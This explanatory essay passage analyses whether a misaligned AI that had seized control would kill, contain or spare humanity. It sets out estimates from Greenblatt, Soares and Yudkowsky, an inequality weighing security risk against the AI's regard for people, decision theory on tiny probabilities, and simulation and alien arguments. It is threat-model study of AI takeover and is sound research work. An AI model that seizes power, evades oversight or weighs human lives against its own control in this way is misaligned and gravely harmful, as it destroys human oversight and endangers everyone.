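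Soares doubted that humans are kind in this sense. If we met a young alien species, we would probably try to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. An AI might likewise grant people's most foolish wishes, or steer them into becoming something they would have hated. Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them, and put the chance at no less than about one in a thousand.

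Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault answers people who argue from a small c alone. They say the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would not need the Earth's share. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on a particular cookie "if he wanted to", but whether he wants it matters far more than how rich he is. If Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy about 2.2 billion of them, but there are far more possible things than that, so the chance that he would buy any particular one is small.

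It's true that a small c doesn't make v larger than c, but it doesn't make v zero either. Several commenters thought Arnault was a poor example of someone who gives nothing away. One pointed out that he had given eight-figure sums to charity, and another estimated his donations at about $100 million, more than a million times $77. A third noted that humanity would only be asking to keep something it already has, which is easier to grant than a gift. Somebody else answered that the AI's many predecessors might each have as good a claim to a planet, and if the AI treated every such claim alike, sparing humanity would commit it to giving up much more.

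Yudkowsky also argues that people couldn't buy their sunlight. According to the economic theory of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the theory assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't guarantee that a worker produces enough to pay for their food, and many horses went to glue factories after cars replaced them. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends this to an AI that wants to learn truths. It argues that keeping humans to talk to would not be the best way to learn them. If so, people's usefulness adds practically nothing to v, which must come from the AI caring about people or from outsiders who care about them.

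In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would provide the energy to keep people alive only if it preferred that result to everything else it could do with the energy. They compare this to things most people could easily do but don't, such as keeping forty-one stones in their house or giving the nearest anthill all the sugar it could eat.

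Another page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* from If Anyone Builds It, supposes that an AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences might still distort this one. It might edit people to suit its tastes, much as humans who love nature might remove its most agonising parasites, or it might count nearly every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Such an AI cares about something close to humanity, but its v for the people now alive could still be zero, or negative if they were using space it wanted for the version it preferred.

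### Does caring slightly mean giving slightly?

One critic of Greenblatt's post thinks it is a mistake to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

A little mathematics shows when the critic is right. Suppose the AI gives a share x of its resources to humans and the rest to its other projects, and it puts a weight a on humans and 1 − a on the projects. If every extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the total value is

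a × x + (1 − a) × (1 − x)

which is highest at x = 0 whenever a is below one half. Humans get nothing, even if the AI gives them 49% of the weight. But if returns diminish, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, the total is

a × ln x + (1 − a) × ln(1 − x)

which is highest at x = a. In that case, an AI that puts a billionth of its weight on humans gives them a billionth of its resources.

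Greenblatt replied that the estimate doesn't assume diminishing returns. By slight caring, Greenblatt means a willingness to give up between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to be. An AI that prefers that humans survive but would prefer another galaxy even more has what Greenblatt calls a slight preference instead. People often show slight caring. Even someone who usually tries to maximise total happiness probably wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. The critic thought this described people fairly but was a poor description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning.

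Greenblatt defines v in the inequality as the share the AI would give up, so an AI that cares about humanity in this sense would give up that share by definition. It is less clear whether v would stay the same as the AI grew richer. An AI that valued humanity as much as one star, and expected to reach every star it could, would have a v of about 10⁻²¹ and would kill everyone to avoid almost any delay.

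An AI could care about every human being and still have a v far too small to save them. A comment under the Redwood Research version of the post imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as much value as eight million stars. If the part of the universe it can reach shrinks at the rate Ord estimates, a month's delay would lose it about 14 billion stars, so it would wait only about 25 minutes to keep everyone alive. The commenter, who meant the numbers only as an illustration, thought such an AI would slow its expansion a little to spare people.

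### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people alive at the time will die, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25%. Extinction here means that everyone dies within 300 years because of the takeover.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion destroys what people need to live | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, counting extinction |
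| The AI wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, counting extinction |
| Killing people helps the AI gain or keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Greenblatt applies the last row only to cases where industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected death toll is about half of humanity.

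Even a tiny motive to keep people alive could save them from industrial expansion, because working around them would take so few of the AI's resources. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least this much motive, either from its own preferences or from trade (*Should an agent act on chances this small?* considers trade with aliens and simulations). But in about a fifth of those cases the motive isn't enough. Several AIs might be competing too fiercely to slow down, or the AI might never get round to it. Human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even ones that take few resources.

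The same tiny motive probably couldn't save people if killing them helped the AI secure power. Suppose killing most of humanity raised the AI's chance of keeping control from 98% to 99%. That increase is worth 1% of everything the AI hopes to achieve, so it would spare people only if it valued them at more than 1% of that total. If it valued them at one billionth of the total, the motive would be ten million times too small. Greenblatt thinks only a large motive could make much difference here, such as if keeping humans alive were one of the AI's main aims.

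So a contained humanity's chances depend on which of these situations it more closely resembles. If the guards keep R × L below one billionth, a tiny motive is enough to spare humans, as with industrial expansion. But in the earlier example, with a yearly hazard of one in ten thousand for the first century, the expected loss is about 0.4%. An AI would accept that only if humans made up more than 0.4% of everything it valued, and Greenblatt gives just a 30% chance that the motive exceeds even 0.1%. Storing everyone for the first thousand years would cut the expected loss to seven parts in a million, but an AI with a v of one billionth would still do better never to revive them.

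Greenblatt's guesses also give a rough ceiling on how often the security motive could matter. In 15% of takeovers, the AI has too little motive to spare people even if it only had to work around them, so they would die anyway. In 30%, its motive to spare them is large enough that only a substantial danger would outweigh it. In the remaining 55% or so, a small danger from rivals could determine whether people survive. The 5% chance of extinction from killing for power is much lower than this ceiling, and it mostly concerns AIs that don't yet have full control.

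Others put very different numbers into the same outline. One commenter on Greenblatt's post gives only a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little, and expects most of that to come from aliens. A commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then lowered it to about a third, and later to about 20%.

John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt in 2026, expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. His guesses imply that about 89% of people would die if an AI took over. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Once hospitals, power grids and armies failed, survivors would be much easier to kill. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill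 everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills about half the passengers.

Levin's argument is mostly about whether a contained humanity would ever exist. During a war, R × L is large, so the AI has a strong reason to kill people before it has guards in place. The argument is less informative about an AI that has already disarmed them. The security argument is entirely about whether the AI would choose outright extinction or let a tiny remnant of humanity survive in zoo-like conditions, but Levin's overall forecast combines those two outcomes in one 29% chance.

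Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh gains and losses in terms of galaxies. Current systems tend to defy people when they lapse into a delusional or malicious persona, and a more powerful one might kill everyone even though it would lose a great deal by doing so. We can't use the inequality to predict what such an AI would do. But an AI this unstable might have trouble keeping control of the world for billions of years.

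*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and has joined OpenAI's board. He still considers mass death a serious possibility. In a lecture that November, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if they couldn't keep their environment habitable. Both dangers come before the long containment that the security argument is about.

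### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

We have the best evidence for c, what the AI gives up by keeping people. We know how much energy a body needs and how much sunlight reaches the Earth. For an AI that spreads to other stars, even all the Earth's sunlight is a negligible share of the total, and delay matters more. At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe. Greenblatt thinks it would take at most three years to avoid destroying the Earth, which would lose about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The length of the delay is a guess, and the three cases set c at a trillionth, which allows for less than two days. With three years' delay, an AI with a v of one billionth would accept at most a 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of losing everything.

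The speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit how far a rival could reach, which puts a ceiling on the severity, L. Nobody has evidence about how much a rival could take within those limits before the ruling AI stopped it. The cumulative risk, R, is even less certain. The record of nuclear inspections shows how human inspectors fail, but we can't use it to determine whether a superintelligence's guards would fail once in a billion years or once in 10¹⁹ years.

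The difficulty of killing everyone, k, is disputed. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American think tank, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would not be easy. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that past genocides show how easily whoever controls a population can kill it, even with simple technology. An AI in control would also have billions of years to kill everyone. This is a good reason to think k is small for a ruling AI, which would already have guards beside every person.

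But a small k could still matter when the other quantities are around a billionth. Suppose an attempt to kill everyone had a one-in-a-million chance of driving a group into hiding when it would otherwise have stayed under watch, and such a group had a one-in-a-thousand chance of building a rival that took everything. The expected loss from killing would then be one billionth of everything the AI had. Even an AI with no regard for people would spare them if containment carried less risk than that and took few enough resources. The AI's lack of hurry also helps people slightly, since it could put off killing them until it was sure the attempt would succeed.

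The value the AI puts on humans, v, is the hardest to estimate, and the little evidence about it comes from models that are far from ruling the world. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had large language models compare different quantities of things, such as lives in various countries, and used their answers to calculate how many units of one thing a model treated as equal to one unit of another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It also valued the wellbeing of some other AI agents above that of some humans. If asked directly, it might still deny favouring one country's people.

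These exchange rates suggest that a model can give human lives some weight, but not the weight its makers would want. However, the researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to each good, which assumes diminishing returns of the kind that would lead a model to give a small share of its resources to something it values slightly. They didn't ask what fraction of a galaxy a model would give up for humanity. When a commenter on Soares's post suggested that language models already seem to care about people, Soares replied that the ability to predict how a caring person sounds is little evidence of caring. Even if a model did care, Soares would expect a much more powerful one to pursue things that only resemble what people want.

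## Should an agent act on chances this small?

The break-even inequality in the previous section weights a chance of losing everything in proportion to its size, however small. This is *expected-value maximization*, in which an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Philosophers and economists often replace value with *utility*, a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this version is the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally.

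Many people think maximizing expected value gives tiny chances too much weight. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks you for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if you maximize expected value and put no limit on how good an outcome can be, the stranger can always promise enough to make paying worthwhile.

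A ruling AI that killed eight billion people to avoid a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of losing everything might seem to be making the same mistake. If 10¹⁷ AIs did this, about one would have prevented a disaster, and the rest would have destroyed something they valued slightly and gained nothing.

### Fanaticism and its rivals

Philosophers use the word *fanaticism* for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough prize is always better than a sure thing. In an example from *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a fanatic would give up Utopia, however good it is, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently better Mega Utopia.

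Wilkinson (2022) accepts acting on chances this small in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. In his main example, you can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Expected-value maximization favours the research even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

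Wilkinson defends acting on tiny chances of enormous value without assuming that expected-value maximization is right. Suppose you can save one life for certain, or ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999. The second option seems better. A third option that saves vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability seems better still, and so on. If every step is an improvement, the last option is better than the first, even though it has almost no chance of saving anyone. Wilkinson admits that someone could deny that one of the steps is an improvement, but argues that this has stranger consequences. For example, which of two options is better could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, even though neither option affects that.

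In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Kosonen reports that Monton's threshold is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two thousand trillion. Monton's reason, as Wilkinson explains it, is that we live only once. Maximizing expected value works well on average over many decisions, but a human life is too short for one-in-a-trillion gambles to average out.

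This reason is weaker for a ruling AI that might make decisions for billions of years. But a total loss would end the series of decisions, so no later gains could offset it. And if the risk from humans over all time is only 10⁻¹⁷, even an AI that lasts as long as the Sun will almost certainly never suffer that loss. A long run of decisions doesn't justify a gamble that will probably fail throughout the run. Kosonen makes a similar point with a story in which Satan offers humanity a chance of bliss in exchange for fifty years of torture, and repeats the offer every fifty years. Humanity could accept all 20 million offers and still be less likely to win even once than to pick one particular atom from the universe at random.

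The philosopher Nicholas Smith gives a different reason for ignoring small chances. No real agent can calculate probabilities precisely, so any decision rule must allow a margin of error. An agent may ignore events with a probability of zero, so it should also be free to ignore those with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs a margin of error too, which would let the agent ignore slightly larger chances, then slightly larger ones again, until it may ignore everything.

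Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that no position avoids all such trouble. In their example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. You make 50,000 swaps and die that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

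You could accept all the swaps, which Beckstead and Thomas call "reckless", or refuse one, which they call "timid". You could also claim that every swap was an improvement but that the last ticket is still worse than the first. Recklessness leads you to prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Timidity means that at some point you would refuse a very slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize.

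Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even less plausible for losses than for gains, and the ruling AI faces a possible loss. An AI that was timid about losses would sometimes accept a small chance of a vast disaster to avoid a slightly higher chance of a much milder one. So the attitude most likely to stop the AI from eliminating humans over a tiny residual risk is also one of the hardest to defend.

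But the security argument doesn't require full fanaticism. A fanatic cares about a chance of any size if the stakes are large enough, but the most the ruling AI can lose is everything it has or could get. If it values humans at a billionth of that, it only has to take chances of around one in a billion seriously, and it could do so while still refusing to pay the mugger.

### Judging years or judging policies

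If the ruling AI ignored chances below some threshold, its decision about humans could depend on how it divided up time. The table assumes that the AI uses Monton's threshold, places a billionth of its total value on humans, spread evenly over the Sun's remaining life, and would lose everything to a rival. The table leaves out the resources the AI uses to keep people.

| Yearly chance of a rival | Total over 5 × 10⁹ years | If the AI judges each year separately | If the AI judges the whole period |
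|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 0.5% | Kills | Kills |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Spares, because it ignores the risk | Kills |
| 10⁻¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Spares, because it ignores the risk | Spares, because humans are worth the risk |
| 10⁻²⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Spares, because it ignores the risk | Spares, because it ignores the risk |

The two ways of judging give different answers when the yearly chance is between 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The year is also an arbitrary unit. At a yearly chance of 10⁻¹⁷, the risk reaches Monton's threshold after fifty years, so an AI would ignore it if it made forty-year plans but not if it made sixty-year plans. An AI that judged each day separately could ignore a yearly chance of 10⁻¹³, even though that adds up to one in two thousand by the time the Sun dies.

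An AI with no threshold would avoid this problem. Sparing people for one year carries about one five-billionth of the total risk and brings one five-billionth of the benefit, so an AI that maximizes expected value would reach the same answer for one year as for the whole period.

People who favour ignoring small chances mostly agree that one should add up repeated risks first. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of a seatbelt. The chance that it will save your life is tiny on any one trip but about one in a hundred over a lifetime of driving, so it makes sense to decide once to wear it on every trip. Kosonen reports that Monton and Smith also want people to judge similar choices together. If the total chance is above the threshold for ignoring it, people shouldn't ignore it in any of the individual choices.

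Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, gives a more exact version, in which the agent replaces the very best and very worst results with less extreme ones rather than ignoring every unlikely outcome. Pruss suggests doing this for whole policies rather than single decisions. Otherwise, someone who lived for ever and kept turning down the same small chance of an enormous benefit would almost surely miss out on infinite value. The same reasoning applies to losses. An AI that ignored a yearly chance of 10⁻¹⁷ of meeting a rival would almost certainly meet one long before Pace's 10³⁶ years were over.

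Judging whole policies therefore removes most of the protection that a threshold seems to give people. With Monton's threshold, an AI that planned for the Sun's lifetime would ignore humans only if the yearly chance was below 10⁻²⁵. A higher threshold would protect people better. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below about one in 10,000, which would let the same AI ignore yearly chances up to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. But nobody has a good argument for one threshold over another, and these two differ by a factor of 200 billion.

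A ruling AI that was actually a group would have the same problem among its members. In one of Kosonen's examples, many asteroids are heading towards Earth. Each has only a tiny chance of hitting, and each defence system can stop only one. If the operators all ignore the chance from their own asteroid, at least one asteroid will probably hit. Suppose eight million AIs each guarded a settlement of a thousand people, with a 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the settlement would ever produce a rival. Each AI could ignore the chance from its own settlement, but the total chance of a rival would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹, three times what humans are worth to the AI in the table.

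Kosonen's solution is for agents to consider what they can achieve together. But if they include enough other agents, they might never ignore a small chance, and then they would be back to maximizing expected value.

Adding up chances makes sense only if they are separate. Kosonen points out that if a huge number of people paid Pascal's mugger, the chance of anyone winning would still be tiny, because either the mugger has magical powers or he doesn't. The same applies to the earlier worry about a way of computing that the guards could never recognise, since it either exists or it doesn't. An AI that used Monton's threshold and put the chance that it exists at 10⁻¹⁷ could ignore it even when judging the whole future.

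*An epistemic defense of rounding down*, by researchers at Rethink Priorities, gives another reason for ignoring such possibilities. Our evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite probability for something extremely unlikely, so it is sometimes reasonable to treat the probability as zero. A ruling AI could calculate the chance that ten independent sensors would fail on the same day, but it would have much more trouble judging whether the chance of an unknown kind of computer was 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁵.

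But an AI that ignores small chances might still use them to break ties. In the version of the rule that Beckstead and Thomas consider most defensible, extreme outcomes too unlikely to count still decide between options that are otherwise equally good. The rule therefore protects people only if the AI already has some reason to spare them, such as regard for their welfare. Without one, it could kill them over a chance that it would otherwise ignore.

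### What the AI wants

An AI that wants as many resources as possible, and values each additional star as much as the last, will treat a chance of losing half the stars as half as bad as the same chance of losing them all. An AI with other goals would weigh the two losses differently.

The AI might have *bounded* value, meaning that there is a limit to how good things can get for it. Suppose x galaxies give it x/(1 + x) of the maximum, so that one galaxy gives it half and a billion galaxies bring it within a billionth of the limit. For three situations, the table compares what this AI would lose with the losses of an AI whose value is proportional to its resources and of one that wants only to maximize its chance of never losing control.

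| What the AI wants | Loss from giving up a trillionth of its resources | Loss if a rival takes half | Loss if a rival takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many resources as possible | 10⁻¹² | 50% | 100% |
| Bounded value | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻⁹ | 100% |
| Never to lose control | None, if it didn't need them for security | 100% | 100% |

An AI with bounded value could spare people and lose almost nothing. It would hardly mind a rival that took only half of its galaxies, but it would still care about one that could take everything. Bounded value therefore helps people a great deal if the ruling AI can stop a rival that has broken out, and very little if it can't.

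Beckstead and Thomas point out that agents with bounded value have to consider things they can't affect. If the AI believed that similar AIs elsewhere already had a billion galaxies full of what it valued, total value would be close to the maximum whatever happened. Losing all its own galaxies would then reduce that value by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the maximum. Whether it killed people on Earth might therefore depend on what it believed was happening in places it could never visit.

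The AI that wants only to keep control is the most dangerous to humans. It compares the chance of losing control if people live with the chance if they die, and picks the lower one. Better guards could reduce the difference to 10⁻⁴⁵ without changing its choice, because it has no other goal to weigh against that difference. Finding people interesting or useful wouldn't change its choice either, unless they were useful for keeping control. Such an AI isn't fanatical in the philosophers' sense, since it doesn't multiply a tiny chance by vast stakes.

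The AI might still spare people if trying to kill them was riskier than guarding them, or if keeping them alive protected it from someone else. Its goal of never losing control could also give it no basis for choosing. If its other dangers stayed equally likely every year for ever, its chance of never losing control would be zero whether people lived or died. The goal would be a reason to kill them only if the AI could make those other dangers fall fast enough to have some chance of keeping control for ever.

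### Tiny chances on the other side

An AI that worried about extremely unlikely rivals would also have to consider unlikely ways in which killing people could hurt it. Chakrabarti (2025) lists many of these in an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity. The letter revises a 2023 version by James Miller and others, and was written in the hope that it will end up in AI training data.

The AI might be in a simulation that tests how it treats people once it believes it has won. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano explains that in worlds where humans kept control of AI, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had beaten humanity, and give real resources to those that behaved kindly. An AI that had really won might be unable to tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to be kind too. Christiano thinks people would give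 up much more than a billionth of a universe in exchange for survival.

If the ruling AI gave a 1% chance that it was in such a test, and expected a reward of a billionth of a universe for sparing people, then sparing them would be worth about 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could hope for. That is ten times the share of its resources it might spend on keeping them (a trillionth, or 10⁻¹²), but only a hundredth of the expected loss from a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of a rival taking everything. If the reward were a thousandth of a universe, sparing people would be worth 10⁻⁵, far more than either amount.

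The same offer would be much more attractive to an AI with bounded value. If it has really won, it already has nearly everything it wants and loses almost nothing by being kind. If it is in a simulation, it has almost nothing, and a reward of one galaxy would give it half of the maximum possible value. With a 1% chance of being in a simulation, the expected reward is 0.5% of the maximum.

But somebody might also run simulations that reward AIs for killing people. For example, a ruling AI might want to know which of its possible successors would be too lenient with prisoners. This motive seems less common than people's wish to survive, but nobody can count the simulations.

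The ruling AI might also meet aliens who cared how it had treated humanity. They could reward it for keeping people alive, or distrust or punish it for killing them. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that even if the average alien doesn't care about us, there may be enough aliens that some do. According to Chakrabarti, the AI might not be able to deceive them by killing humans and recreating them later, since the aliens could have picked up our old radio signals and worked out what had happened.

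Another commenter in the same discussion notes that future humans or aliens might not think it important to protect the people now alive, and could ask the AI for something else. Soares has suggested that aliens might also accept stored scans of people. If so, the AI would have little reason to take the risk of keeping people awake.

Christiano's other suggestion, *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), involves no contact. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many other AIs that reason in much the same way. If the ruling AI decides to be kind to the species that built it, that is evidence that the others are making similar decisions. Some of them may then be kind to beings whose goals the ruling AI shares. Christiano thinks this is enough reason for an AI to care "a tiny, tiny bit" about whatever matters a lot to an evolved civilisation.

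Whether this works depends on how the AI makes decisions. An agent following *evidential decision theory* picks the act that would be the best news about the world, including news about people it can't influence. An agent following *causal decision theory* considers only what its act would cause, so AIs beyond its reach are irrelevant. Kosonen cites an argument by William MacAskill and others that an altruistic agent unsure which theory is right should generally follow the evidential one, because all those similar decisions raise the stakes. An AI that cared only about its own territory would gain nothing from kindness elsewhere under either theory.

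Killing people would also be hard or impossible to undo. Chakrabarti argues that an AI about to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, and might discover a use for humans. It might want to study them to prepare for meeting other biological species, or come to believe in a morality that values them. Bringing humanity back could take more resources than preserving it, and the new humans would have good reason not to trust the AI. This gives the AI a strong reason not to destroy all trace of people, but a weaker one to leave them free to build things, since it could keep most of its options by scanning everyone and storing the results.

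Chakrabarti also suggests that by sparing its creators, the ruling AI could encourage its own distant colonies to do the same. In the earlier example of colonies around 100 million stars, about 100,000 colonies rebelled for every rival that humans built. If a rebellion did as much harm as a human-built rival, making rebellions just one part in 100,000 less likely would offset the risk of sparing people. However, the ruling AI would have overthrown its creators before sparing them, and its colonies might copy the overthrow too.

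Finally, the attempt to kill people might fail in some unexpected way. Chakrabarti warns that developers could have hidden something in the AI's programming that would harm it if it turned on humans, or that another AI loyal to humans could be hiding. Both possibilities seem much less likely after a thousand years of unchallenged rule than on the first day.

### Does the sum have an answer?

In the 2022 exchange, the commenter who proposed drones for every person thought that simulations and cooperation with aliens mattered on the scale of the AI's whole civilisation, whereas guarding and feeding people would take only a tiny part of the Solar System. The difference in scale is enormous, although Pace didn't see the relevance. If the AI can reach 10²¹ stars, a one-in-a-trillion chance of increasing everything it will ever own by a billionth is worth as much as the whole Solar System. That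 easily outweighs the resources people would use, but not necessarily the residual risk, because a rival that took everything would also do harm on the scale of the whole civilisation.

Soares is unconvinced by most of this, calling the wider set of arguments "galaxy-brained" and saying that ECL has seemed like "mumbojumbo" on every close look so far. But Soares doesn't claim high confidence that the arguments fail, and accepts that humanity might end up in an alien zoo or with a small future of its own. Soares's main objection is that none of this matters much compared with what happens to the rest of the universe. Another commenter complains that relying on helpful aliens means giving up on solving the problem ourselves. That may be a good reason for people not to count on these arguments, but it doesn't affect whether a ruling AI would find them convincing.

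For some AIs, the sum might not have an answer even in principle. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence may support a spread of possible futures so extreme that their expected value is undefined. He compares it to the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins or loses an amount that grows with the number of tosses. The player's expected winnings are 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on forever. Added in that order, the terms come to about 0.69, but reordering them can give any total. If the future is like this, someone who relies on expected value alone can't say that any option is better than any other.

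An AI that placed no upper limit on value could face this problem with humans. A rival might take away its chance of an infinite future, while someone running a simulation might offer it one. If the AI was reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, those two possibilities would outweigh all finite considerations, including the resources people use and any slight fondness it had for them. It would have almost no evidence about which possibility was more likely.

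An AI that cared only about the resources within its reach could calculate an answer, but the answer would depend on guesses. If the reward is a thousandth of a universe, sparing people has an expected value of 10⁻⁵ of a universe when the chance of being in a test is 1%, and 10⁻¹⁵ when the chance is one in a trillion. The residual risk from people is just as uncertain. In most cases, the AI would probably be more confident that it should give people some of its resources than that it should accept any danger from them, which favours keeping them in storage.

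An AI would be inconsistent, though, if it worried about a Ramanujan figure who might appear once in 10¹⁷ years but dismissed simulations and aliens as far-fetched. Most people who have thought about simulations would put the chance of being in one well above 10⁻¹⁷. The AI could ignore all tiny chances, but then it would have no reason to fear well-guarded humans. An AI that wants only to keep control is the exception. No reward would tempt it to spare people, so it would do so only if it feared simulators or aliens who might side with them more than it feared the people themselves.
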